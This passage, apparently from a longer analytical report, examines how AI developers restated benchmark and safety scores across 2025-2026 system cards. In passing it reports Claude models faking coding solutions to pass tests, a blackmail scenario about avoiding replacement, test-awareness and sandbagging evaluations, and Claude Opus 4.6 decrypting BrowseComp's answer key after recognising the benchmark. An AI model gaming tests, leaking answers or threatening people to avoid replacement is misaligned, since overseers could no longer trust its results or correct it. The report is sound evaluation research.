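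In the retest, the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if the model had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, below the preview's 75.7%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores, on 100 tasks each, is about 6.6 points, so chance does not plausibly explain a gap of nearly 23 points.

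At high effort, the model answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That is close to the preview's best score, but the tasks that came back first tended to be the easier ones. Counting the missing tasks as wrong would give about 30%, less than the model scored at low effort. ARC Prize asked people not to report the 82% as a result and left high effort off the leaderboard. It later published a high-effort score for o3 on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* gives that score as 6.5%.

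The 75.7% score is still correct for the model that OpenAI built and ARC Prize tested. The relabelling changed only what readers could infer about the product. The retest can't show how much of the drop came from the weights, the smaller amount of computation or the training data, because all three changed together.

ARC Prize has also revised its cost estimate for the December run twice, but not the scores. In spring 2025 it used the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, and estimated that the larger configuration might have cost $30,000 per task. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimate to $4,560. ARC Prize seems not to have applied the new price to one row of its table, which lists 111 million tokens at $66,772, or about $600 per million. At the new price, the cost would be $8,880.

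A similar dispute arose in the same week over FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI had said that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems with a lot of computation. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, measured about 10% for the released model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch suggested the gap might be due to OpenAI using a better harness, more computation or a different selection of problems (180 from a November 2024 version of the test, compared with Epoch's 290 from a February 2025 version). OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and practical use, which could lead to benchmark "disparities".

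OpenAI was somewhat more explicit about versions for the released o3 than it had been for o1. The o3 card states that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and that METR's results came from earlier checkpoints. Testers who compared images and answers by hand used several checkpoints, and OpenAI pooled their ratings.

### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and outside testers soon reported that they couldn't reproduce the company's scores. Critics accused Meta of gaming the benchmarks. According to Particle's *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta denied this and attributed the gaps to differences between the cloud services that ran the models. BusinessGhana reported that Meta admitted the same month that it had promoted scores from a different version of a model from the one it had made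 available to developers.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation*. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* identifies the models as versions of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout.

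LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving Meta and critical of its direction, and the published quotations don't identify the benchmarks or the size of the effect. Meta's own admission makes his account easier to believe. Al-Dahle's explanation could still be partly right, since a badly configured cloud service can lower any model's score. Faulty hosting should produce scores that vary between services and recover after a fix, but if Meta had tested another variant, the gap should persist wherever people run the released weights.

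Reporting the best variant's score on each benchmark is misleading even if every score is accurate. Suppose one variant scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on conversation, and another scores 60% on mathematics and 80% on conversation. A table that lists the better result for each benchmark would show 80% on both, which neither variant achieves.

### The "impossible tasks" correction

Anthropic's first known correction of a safety result in this period concerned cheating at programming. Its "impossible tasks" test gives Claude coding requests that look like a real user's but can't be completed because of a bug, a missing component or some other obstacle. The model works in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, until it admits it can't finish or fakes a solution, for instance by writing code that merely satisfies the tests. A classifier counts the faked solutions. Anthropic runs the test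 once with minimal instructions and once with an "anti-hack prompt" that tells the model to write only general solutions.

In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the rates with the anti-hack prompt were 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* for Claude Opus 4.1, published on 5 August 2025, gives different rates.

| Model | Anti-hack prompt, May card | Anti-hack prompt, August addendum | Minimal instructions, August addendum |
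|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 5% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 7% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not yet released | 18% | 52% |

A footnote in the addendum explains the changes. The changes with minimal instructions were minor and came from a larger sample. With the anti-hack prompt, Anthropic had found an error in its original number for Opus 4. The footnote does not describe the error. It also lists the Sonnet 4 figure as corrected but mentions the error only for Opus 4, so Sonnet 4's drop from 10% to 7% could partly reflect the larger sample.

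The correction reversed the ranking. When told not to cheat, Opus 4 cheated nearly three times as often as Sonnet 4, and about one Opus 4 task in five still ended in a fake solution. Someone who had only the May card in August would have believed that Opus 4 cheated half as often as Sonnet 4 under that instruction, and that the instruction almost eliminated the behaviour in Opus 4.

A reader of the addendum alone would have had the correct figures and, in the footnote, the old ones. The most misled reader would have been one who took Opus 4.1's score from the addendum and Opus 4's from the May card, because going from 5% to 18% looks like a serious deterioration. Measured the same way, Opus 4 scores 19% and Opus 4.1 scores 18%.

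Anthropic corrected the May card itself on 2 September, four weeks after publishing the right figures in the addendum. In the changelog, it said that the numbers for the test were incorrect, referred to a footnote and acknowledged the addendum. During those four weeks, the company had two documents online with different figures for the same model, and only the newer one contained a warning.

The addendum mentions a second error in the May card, which incorrectly displayed two scores from a test of whether a model can help someone evade screening of synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic redrew the chart for all models but did not print the old values. According to the addendum, Opus 4.1 was still far from reliably meeting the criteria these two scores concern, so the scores were part of the evidence that its abilities in this area remained limited. The May card's changelog has no entry about the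 chart.

Anthropic also discloses in the addendum that it ran its blackmail test on snapshots "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released models. The test simulates a scenario in which a model can avoid replacement only by threatening someone.

### Changelogs

The May card's changelog has an entry dated 16 July 2025 for an added footnote and some formatting changes. Anthropic also kept changelogs for its next models, though the entries vary a good deal in importance. The only entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 10 October, corrects a cited paper's first author in a footnote.

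The changelog for Claude Opus 4.5 contains a more serious correction. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart of ARC-AGI-1 scores because it had shown results on the public test set instead of the non-public tasks. Anthropic also corrected its statement that the model had trained only on the public training set. It had reshuffled the public training and test tasks and trained the model on a selection from both. The first chart may therefore have shown scores on tasks that the model had seen during training. Anthropic adds that all reported numbers came from the non-public tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the old chart unless it means only the numbers in the corrected card.

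A changelog is more useful when its entries explain the changes they list. The September entry for the impossible tasks identified the test, but the explanation was in a footnote. The 2026 entry on BrowseComp can be understood without a footnote.

OpenAI sometimes dated a change in the body of a card instead. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, it marked the section on the models' written reasoning as added on 24 April, about a week after the release. These examples come from two companies and don't show whether Google DeepMind or xAI kept comparable changelogs.

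### OpenAI's standing notice

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, includes a general warning that the figures for "live models" such as o3 come from the newest versions of those models, so they can differ a little from the launch results.

The sentence appeared before GPT-5, in OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* from April 2025, with o1 as the example. (OpenAI's website dates that card 1 March 2024, which must be a mistake, since o1 came out nine months later.) The earlier o1 card warned only that o1's own scores might change.

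The notice makes clear that the figures in an older model's column may differ from its launch results. It leaves out nearly everything needed to interpret a difference: which values changed, what they were before, which snapshot OpenAI used and when it ran the test. It also gives only one reason for a change, a newer version of the model, although the published numbers suggest there were others.

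| Model and measure | Earlier card | Later card |
|---|---|---|
| o1, PersonQA, correct | 0.55 (December 2024) | 0.47 (April 2025) |
| o1, PersonQA, hallucinated | 0.20 (December 2024) | 0.16 (April 2025) |
| o1, harmless requests answered | 0.93 (December 2024) | 0.86 (April 2025) |
| o1, SimpleQA, correct | 0.47 (December 2024) | 0.47 (April 2025) |
| o3, SimpleQA, correct | 0.49 (April 2025) | 0.54 (August 2025) |
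| o4-mini, SimpleQA, correct | 0.20 (April 2025) | 0.24 (August 2025) |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA, correct | 0.38 (December 2024) | 0.44 (August 2025) |

PersonQA consists of questions about people, and SimpleQA consists of about 4,000 short factual questions. On PersonQA, o1 gave fewer right answers in the later card but also fewer invented ones. If the rates of right and invented answers are both shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, o1 answered 75% of the questions in December and 63% in April. In both months, about three quarters of its answers were right. A newer snapshot that declined to answer more often would produce this pattern, and so would a change in the instructions or the grader.

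The SimpleQA results are harder to explain by new snapshots alone. Between the earlier and later cards, the scores of o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o all rose by four to six points. With 4,000 questions, the standard error of a single score is less than one point, so these rises are not due to chance. A change in the test, such as a new prompt or a more lenient grader, seems the simpler explanation because it would raise all three scores at once. Three separate model updates could also have raised them by similar amounts, and GPT-4o did change during this time, when OpenAI released an update and then withdrew it in spring 2025. The change in the test is an inference, as OpenAI gives no reason beyond the notice.

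GPT-5's apparent progress over o3 depends on which o3 results are used as the baseline. GPT-5's thinking model answered 55% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, which is one point above the 54% listed for o3 in the same card but six points above the 49% in o3's own card. Within the GPT-5 card, the hallucination rate fell from 46% to 40%, which OpenAI called a slight improvement. Measured from o3's launch figure of 51%, the drop would be 11 points.

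By July 2026 the wording had changed slightly. In the card for GPT-Live-1, OpenAI refers to "previously launched models" instead of "live models", so the sentence also covers models it no longer offers.

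## December 2025 to July 2026: older models tested again

In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.1 Thinking scores 0.930 on violent content. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, the same model scores 0.800. The share of its answers that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 7% to 20%, but in both cards OpenAI warns only that older models' values "may vary slightly" from those at launch.

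The scores are for the not_unsafe metric on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. According to the GPT-5 card, the conversations have several turns and are in several languages, and language models grade the answers. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are not typical of ordinary use.

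| Category | GPT-5.1, Dec. | GPT-5.1, March | GPT-5.1, April | GPT-5.2, Dec. | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.2, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.877 |
| Harassment | 0.749 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Hate | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.808 | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| Sexual | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.940 |
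| Sexual/minors | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.948 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the scores are for the Thinking versions. The December scores for GPT-5.2 are its launch scores, but GPT-5.1 was already an older model by then. The table leaves out categories that differ between cards. For example, the December card has a single "illicit" category, which OpenAI had split into violent and non-violent behaviour by March.

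Between December and April, ten of the 14 scores moved by 2.2 points or less, which fits the word "slightly". The other four, the violence and harassment scores, fell by 4.3 to 13 points. The March values also show changes that can't be seen by comparing only the other two cards. GPT-5.2's "hate" score was 0.923 in December, 0.979 in March and 0.927 in April.

### How many answers are behind each score

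OpenAI does not give the number of conversations in each category, but readers can estimate it from the decimals in the scores, as with UK AISI's hacking tasks. The December card has four violence scores, two for Thinking models and two for the faster Instant models: 0.930, 0.938, 0.946 and 0.953. If every answer counts as either safe or unsafe, these match 120, 121, 122 and 123 safe answers out of 129, and no other total below 200 fits all four.

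The April violence scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 match 52, 57, 54 and 55 out of 65, so the test seems to have had about half as many conversations as in December.

The March card seems to mix scores based on different numbers of answers. The two older models' scores match 47 and 50 out of 55, while GPT-5.4's 0.831 can't come from 55 answers but matches 54 out of 65. OpenAI had apparently tested GPT-5.4 on a newer set of conversations than the older models, or failed to get a grade for some of the older models' answers. In April it changed seven of the nine scores for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but none of GPT-5.4's. It probably retested the older models on the version of the test it had already used for GPT-5.4, but this is an inference, since OpenAI gives no reason beyond its usual notice.

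If it is right, the March card made GPT-5.4 look better in some categories and worse in others than a fair comparison would have.

| Category | GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.2, March card | Same lead, April card |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | +7.7 points | +0.7 |
| Hate | −3.6 | +1.6 |
| Sexual/minors | −2.5 | +1.8 |
| Violence | −7.8 | −4.6 |

In March, OpenAI called the newer model's improvement over GPT-5.2 on non-violent illicit behaviour statistically significant. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.2's score on a new test rose from 0.923 to 0.993, which removed nearly all of that improvement. On "hate" and "sexual/minors", the model that had scored lower in March now scored higher.

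### New snapshot, grader, policy or prompts

In its notice, OpenAI mentions newer snapshots and otherwise says only that evaluations are "subject to some variation". A new snapshot should change only that model's scores, but the change can be large. In its August update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. On gore, the later name of the violence category, the original scores 0.604, the May version 0.797 and the June version 0.827.

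New snapshots alone are still a poor explanation for the lower violence scores, because all four models would have had to get worse at the same thing. The Instant models fell as well. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gives GPT-5.1 Instant 0.844 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.766, down from 0.938 and 0.946 in December. New snapshots also wouldn't explain why the test shrank from 129 conversations to 65.

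A new grader should move all models' scores in the same direction, mostly in the categories where the old one made mistakes. The clearest example is a test of requests that combine text with images. In December, OpenAI read through the failures on self-harm, found that the grader had wrongly marked some answers as unsafe, and promised to fix it. In March, GPT-5.1's score in that category rose from 0.936 to 0.987, and GPT-5.2's rose from 0.941 to 0.997. None of their scores in the other five image categories moved by more than 0.008. A repaired grader would produce this pattern, but OpenAI did not say in March that it had made the repair.

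A new policy is hard to tell apart from a new grader, because the grader applies the policy. The same answers would fail if OpenAI started to forbid them or if the grader became stricter about them. A reader would need the old and new policies, or the graded answers, to know which had happened.

New prompts can change the total, which is why the decimals are useful, and they can also make a category harder without any change in the models. If OpenAI had only removed 64 easy conversations that every model passed, GPT-5.1, which gave nine unsafe answers in December, would have scored at least 56 out of 65, or 0.862. GPT-5.2, which gave six, would have scored at least 0.908. In April, GPT-5.1 gave 13 unsafe answers and GPT-5.2 gave eight, though chance could account for the few extra failures.

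It could not do so for the Instant models. Their later scores match a total of 128, about the same as in December, but GPT-5.2 Instant's unsafe answers went from seven to 30. OpenAI must have used harder conversations or graded more strictly, unless the model got much worse. When OpenAI split up the "illicit" category, it may also have moved requests for help with violent acts out of "violence". That would have left mainly requests for graphic content in "violence", which matches OpenAI's July definition of the category.

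One model's score can fall much more than another's even if neither model's snapshot has changed. Between March and April, GPT-5.1's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, fell from 0.781 to 0.649, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 0.979 to 0.971. GPT-5.1 may have changed, but harder attacks could have the same effect, since they would lower a weak model's score more than that of a model that resists nearly every attack.

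For violence, then, the best explanation is a change in the test, probably including its prompts. Readers can't tell from the cards how much the prompts, the grader and the policy each contributed, or rule out an effect from new snapshots. OpenAI warned in July about changing policies, graders and datasets in general, but did not connect any of them to a particular score. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-5.6* that changes of method had made many of the measurements incompatible with past cards.

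### Comparing a new model with an old launch score

In the April card, GPT-5.5 scores 0.822 on harassment and GPT-5.2 scores 0.810, so the newer model is 1.2 points better. GPT-5.2's launch card lists 0.859, and comparing GPT-5.5 with that figure would make it look 3.7 points worse.

As with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the apparent decline comes entirely from the older model's restated score, which fell by 4.9 points between the two cards. The second comparison is better, but GPT-5.2's 0.810 is identical to its score in March, so OpenAI may have copied it instead of testing the model again with GPT-5.5. With a gap of 1.2 points and no published sample size, the row is best read as showing no clear difference between the two models.

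### How much a repeated test varies

A model's score varies more between two runs of the same test when there are more prompts that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of a safe answer on each of 65 prompts. The standard error of its score is 5.0 points, and the standard error of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or 7.0 points. If the model instead always passes 45 of the prompts and has a 35% chance on each of the other 20, its average is still 80%, but the standard error of the difference is only 4.6 points, because the prompts it always passes add no variation.

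OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the December card. Its ranges for pass@1 on capability tests include the randomness in a model's attempts at the same problems, but not all of the variation between problems. The ranges can therefore be too narrow when a test has few problems, especially if success rates are near 0% or 100%.

GPT-5.5's violence score fell from 0.846 in April to 0.800 when OpenAI repeated the test in July. The difference is three answers out of 65, which is well within chance. Its self-harm score fell from 0.959 to 0.917, and its "sexual" score rose from 0.925 to 0.944. Without the number of conversations in those two categories, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how unusual those changes are.

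The other models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, had the same scores in July as in April in all eight rows, to the third decimal. Even their "hate" scores were unchanged, although OpenAI had by then merged that category with harassment, where all three had done much worse. OpenAI probably copied these scores from the April card, so an unchanged score may mean only that nobody repeated the test.

OpenAI also estimates how often a new model would break its policies in everyday use. It takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the last reply. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in its own conversations. In half of the categories, the rate of disallowed content in the rewritten replies differed from the real rate by a factor of 1.2 or more, mostly because of noise.

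Changes to this method changed the figures much more. In April, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 0.0086% for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant change in harassment from GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's rate under the changed method must have been close to 0.0086%, about a sixth of the April estimate. OpenAI said the estimates in the two cards can't be compared because it had changed its simulation significantly.

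### UK AISI's network simulation

Outside testers' figures for older models change too. UK AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps across about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but in July it reported two of ten.

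The second figure, two of ten, was already public before July. UK AISI published its own report on GPT-5.5 within about a week of the April card, and the blogger Willison (2026) linked to it on 30 April. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both reported the figure from it. AISI's website also gives a third figure, three of ten, from a round of tests that included a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

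Chance can easily explain all three. A model with a true success rate of 20% has a 27% chance of succeeding exactly once in ten attempts, a 30% chance of succeeding twice and a 20% chance of succeeding three times. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 0.3% and 44.5% (95% confidence interval).

The choice of figure for GPT-5.5 still affects how convincing the next model's progress looks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the simulation in seven of ten attempts. If the two models were equally good, the chance of a gap at least as extreme as seven against one would be about 2% by Fisher's exact test, compared with 7% for seven against two and 18% for seven against three. Sol is probably better whichever figure is used, but the difference is significant at the customary 5% level only with GPT-5.5's oldest figure, one in ten.

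GPT-5.5's score on UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks may have changed for reasons other than chance. The April card gives the model a pass@1 of 66.7%, while Digital Watch quotes an average pass rate of 71.4% from UK AISI's report. GPT-5.4 has 52.4% in both. That only GPT-5.5's figure differs suggests that UK AISI tested a later checkpoint of it or made more attempts. Before the release, UK AISI had used what OpenAI called a "representative launch checkpoint". But the gap is small. With five attempts at each of 21 tasks, it would be the difference between 70 and 75 successes. GPT-5.4's pass@5 in the April card is also 71.4%, so a reader who searches for that number may find the wrong model and metric.

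### Irregular's hacking scenarios

On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.4's average success rate was 11% in OpenAI's March card and 9% in the April card. OpenAI rounds the figures, so the real difference could be from one to three percentage points.

OpenAI does not give the number of attempts. For a drop of two points to exceed two standard errors, Irregular would have needed well over 100 attempts at each scenario in both rounds, which is unlikely for tasks this long. Chance is therefore enough to explain the drop. A drop this small is not evidence that Irregular tested a pre-release checkpoint in March and the released model in April, though it may have done so.

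The revision hardly matters for the comparison with GPT-5.5, whose 26% in April is 2.4 times GPT-5.4's older score and nearly three times the revised one. GPT-5.5's results had also changed slightly by July. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol at 28%, about three points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 25% for GPT-5.5. On a set of shorter network attacks, GPT-5.5 rose from 98% to 100%, while its averages on the two other kinds of short challenge stayed at 92% and 54%.

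### Apollo's awareness rates

Apollo Research measures how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be taking an alignment test. A model that suspects a test might behave differently when it believes the situation is real, so its good behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported a rate of 22.1% for GPT-5.5 in April and 43% for "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint" in July.

This shift is too large to be chance unless Apollo used very few samples. Even with only about 40 independent samples in each round, the difference would exceed two standard errors. Apollo almost certainly had more, because it reported 99.6% accuracy on one of its April tests, which requires more than 200 answers. Samples from the same task tend to resemble each other, which weakens the argument somewhat, but not enough for chance to explain a near doubling.

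Apollo may have counted differently in July. The 22.1% covers samples with "moderate-or-higher" awareness, but OpenAI mentions no such cut-off for the 43%. If Apollo also counted weaker hints, the rate would rise without any change in the model.

It may also have used other tests, and the rate varies widely between tests. In April, 52% of samples showed moderate or higher awareness on a test that rewarded the model for deliberately scoring badly, and none did in the version without that reward. A larger share of tests with that reward would raise the average.

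A third possibility is that the April and July figures come from different checkpoints. The April figure comes from what OpenAI called a representative checkpoint of the final model. Apollo also compared that checkpoint with "a previous checkpoint". The phrase "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint", used in July, could refer to either of these or to another one.

The choice of GPT-5.5 baseline affects how GPT-5.6 Sol's 16% rate reads. Awareness appears to have fallen by almost two-thirds from 43%, but by little more than a quarter from 22.1%. The 43% is the better baseline because OpenAI reports it in the same comparison as Sol's rate, though it may not describe the GPT-5.5 that people use. A July score for GPT-5.4 would have helped to explain why GPT-5.5's two rates differ. If the pre-release GPT-5.4 checkpoint that Apollo measured at 17.3% in the spring had scored about 17% again, the likely cause would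 have been a different GPT-5.5 checkpoint. If its rate had doubled too, the cause would have been the way Apollo measured awareness.

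## February to July 2026: new scoring rules for old tests

In April 2026, OpenAI changed how it scores HealthBench and, unusually, published a reason and a formula. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI also recomputed the scores of four older models. The formula is easy to check, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 scored so much worse than in its own card seven weeks earlier.

### HealthBench's length penalty

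OpenAI grades each HealthBench answer against a rubric of criteria specific to that conversation. A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria that earn points. OpenAI accepts that extra length can be valuable, but argues that needlessly long answers can be less useful to users and clinicians. A developer could also raise a model's score by making its answers longer, without making the model any better.

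To estimate what length is worth, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. On the main HealthBench test, every 500 characters beyond 2,000 cost 2.99 points, and answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − 2.99 × (mean length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.2's answers averaged 2,645 characters in April, 645 over the 2,000-character limit, or 1.29 blocks of 500. At 2.99 points per block, the penalty is 3.9 points, which lowers the score from 60.7 to the published 56.8.

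| Model | March score (mean length) | April unadjusted (mean length) | Penalty | April adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not listed | 63.1 (2,904) | 5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | not listed | 64.2 (4,222) | 13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 (2,676) | 60.7 (2,645) | 3.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6 (3,311) | 55.7 (2,275) | 1.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | not yet released | 58.4 (2,313) | 1.9 | 56.5 |

The formula reproduces every adjusted score to within 0.1, a difference due to rounding. It works with average lengths because the adjustment is linear, so adjusting each answer and then averaging gives the same result as adjusting the average.

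Knowing the length penalty also helps readers catch errors. On HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' use of chatbots, the penalty is 1.47 points per 500 characters. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5's mean response length as 3,818 characters in the table and 3,893 in the text below. Only 3,818 produces the published score of 51.8.

### Why GPT-5.4's unadjusted score fell

The penalty is applied after grading, so it can't have lowered the unadjusted scores. Yet those scores fell by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.6 points for GPT-5.2. The only reason OpenAI gives is an updated implementation of the test, which it doesn't describe.

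GPT-5.4's answers also became almost a third shorter, falling from an average of 3,311 characters to 2,275, while the average length of GPT-5.2's answers hardly changed. Neither a penalty nor a new grader can shorten an existing answer, so GPT-5.4 must have written new answers under conditions that made it briefer.

The shorter answers probably account for most of GPT-5.4's fall. Its answers were 1,036 characters shorter, which at OpenAI's own rate explains 6.2 of the 6.9 points it lost. GPT-5.2's answers were only 31 characters shorter, which explains 0.2 of its 2.6 points.

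The results on the other variants of the test fit this explanation. On HealthBench Hard, where 500 characters are worth 3.92 points, GPT-5.4 fell by 9.8 points and GPT-5.2 by 3.1. If GPT-5.4's answers to the hard questions shrank by as much as its answers overall, the shorter answers would account for 8.1 of the 9.8 points. On HealthBench Consensus, where 500 characters are worth 0.20 points, neither model's score changed by more than 0.2.

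One can also estimate the value of length without relying on OpenAI's rate. Suppose that the updated implementation took the same number of points, c, off both models, and that 500 characters are worth s points. Then

GPT-5.4: 6.9 = c + 2.07s

GPT-5.2: 2.6 = c + 0.06s

which gives s ≈ 2.1 and c ≈ 2.5. On this estimate, the shorter answers cost GPT-5.4 about 4.4 points and the update cost it 2.5. Two models are a thin basis for an estimate, and the update may have affected them differently. Still, both calculations attribute more than half of the fall to shorter answers.

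OpenAI doesn't mention the change in length. A newer snapshot of GPT-5.4 may have been terser, which would fit the standing notice that older models' values come from their latest versions. OpenAI may also have used a different system prompt or verbosity setting in one of the two runs.

### The right baseline for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5's adjusted score of 56.5 is 2.5 points above GPT-5.4's restated score of 54.0. But it is 6.1 points below the 62.6 in GPT-5.4's launch card, so a reader who compared the two cards would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 was much worse at answering health questions.

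The false loss of 6.1 points is the sum of three changes. GPT-5.4's unadjusted score had fallen by 6.9 points, GPT-5.5 beat that lower score by 2.7, and the length penalty then took 1.9 points off GPT-5.5's score. The gain of 2.5 points is fairly secure because the two models wrote answers of nearly the same length, so GPT-5.5 would still be ahead under almost any length penalty.

The restatement also changed how GPT-5.4 compares with GPT-5.2. In March their scores were less than a point apart. In April GPT-5.4 was 5.0 points behind before the penalty and 2.8 behind after it. OpenAI had warned in March of "major length differences" between the two models. Applying the April penalty to the March scores gives 59.3 for GPT-5.2 and 54.8 for GPT-5.4. A careful reader of the March card could have suspected that GPT-5.4 had matched GPT-5.2's score by writing longer answers.

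OpenAI's commentary compares GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's table shows GPT-5.5 slightly behind GPT-5.2 and 1.2 points behind the original GPT-5 of August 2025. In July, OpenAI wrote that HealthBench was approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models and recommended HealthBench Professional instead. GPT-5.5 leads all its predecessors on that version, with or without the penalty.

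### Objections to the penalty

A linear length penalty takes away credit for useful detail as well as padding. It treats a point that a longer answer earns by mentioning a dangerous drug interaction the same as one earned by rambling. OpenAI also estimated the penalty rate on its own models, so the rate may be a poor fit for another company's models.

The bonus for short answers is harder to defend. An empty answer would gain 12 points on HealthBench. No model is likely to exploit this, but smaller bonuses have already changed rankings. In the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 55.6 before the adjustment and GPT-5.5 scores 58.4. Sol's answers average 1,764 characters, so it gains 1.4 points while GPT-5.5 loses 1.9, and Sol then leads 57.0 to 56.5.

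That order depends on the exact rate. Sol's answers were 549 characters shorter than GPT-5.5's, and its unadjusted score was 2.8 points lower, so the two would tie at a penalty of 2.55 points per 500 characters. If the correct rate were more than about 15% below OpenAI's 2.99, GPT-5.5 would lead. The rough estimate of 2.1 from the restated scores would put GPT-5.5 ahead, but it is too uncertain to settle the order.

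OpenAI described Sol's HealthBench Hard result as an improvement over GPT-5.5. Sol scored 1.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 after the adjustment, but 2.7 points lower before it. In the August update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that a newer version of Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench by 3.6 points. The unadjusted lead was only 1.2 points.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the length penalty. Without it, GPT-5.1 would top the April table with answers of more than 4,000 characters, and most people asking about a rash don't want an answer that long. OpenAI doesn't tell the models about the penalty in their prompts, which makes it harder for them to aim for the bonus. It also prints the unadjusted score and the mean length beside each adjusted score, so anyone who dislikes the penalty rate can choose another. A ranking doesn't depend on that choice if it holds with and without the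 penalty. Sol, for example, leads GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional by 64.1 to 57.2 before the penalty and by 60.5 to 51.8 after it.

### BrowseComp answers that came from leaks

In March 2026, after better detection of answers reached by unintended routes, Anthropic made a much smaller correction to BrowseComp, but it treated suspect answers in two ways.

Claude Opus 4.6 took an extreme version of this route. The Decoder reports that the model suspected it was taking a test, went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, and found the encrypted answers and the key in public code. It then wrote a program to decrypt all 1,266 answers. In a more ordinary leak, a model finds an answer that someone has posted on a web page.

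In Claude Sonnet 4.6's best single-agent run, Anthropic marked the nine flagged answers wrong without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. For the multi-agent version, the improved method flagged 11 answers, and Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those problems. Five of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

That second fall is one answer too large, because six lost answers would have left the score at 82.15%, and 82.07% corresponds to seven. Anthropic made the same correction to Claude Opus 4.6, and those figures are consistent. It reports that three of 11 rerun problems came out wrong, and the multi-agent score fell by three answers, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Either one more Sonnet answer changed for a reason not given in the changelog, or the changelog should read four of 11.

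Anthropic doesn't say why it didn't rerun the single-agent test. Two likely reasons are cost and the risk that random variation in a complete rerun would hide the correction. If Sonnet 4.6 had an even chance of solving, say, 300 of the problems and always got the same result on the rest, the standard error of the difference between two runs would be about one point, more than the 0.71 points Anthropic was trying to remove. Marking the nine answers wrong keeps the rest of the run fixed and isolates the effect of the leaks.

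The drawback is that a model which took a shortcut might have solved the problem without it. In the multi-agent run, the model solved five of 11 such problems when they were rerun. At the same rate, it would have solved about four of the nine single-agent problems on a rerun, and the score would be about 74.3%. The published 74.01% is therefore a fair record of the original run, but probably a little low as a measure of what Sonnet 4.6 can do by honest research.

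Anthropic scored the single-agent and multi-agent runs by different rules, which also affects the comparison between them. In the corrected card, the multi-agent run leads by 8.06 points. It would lead by 7.74 points if Anthropic had marked all flagged answers wrong in both runs.

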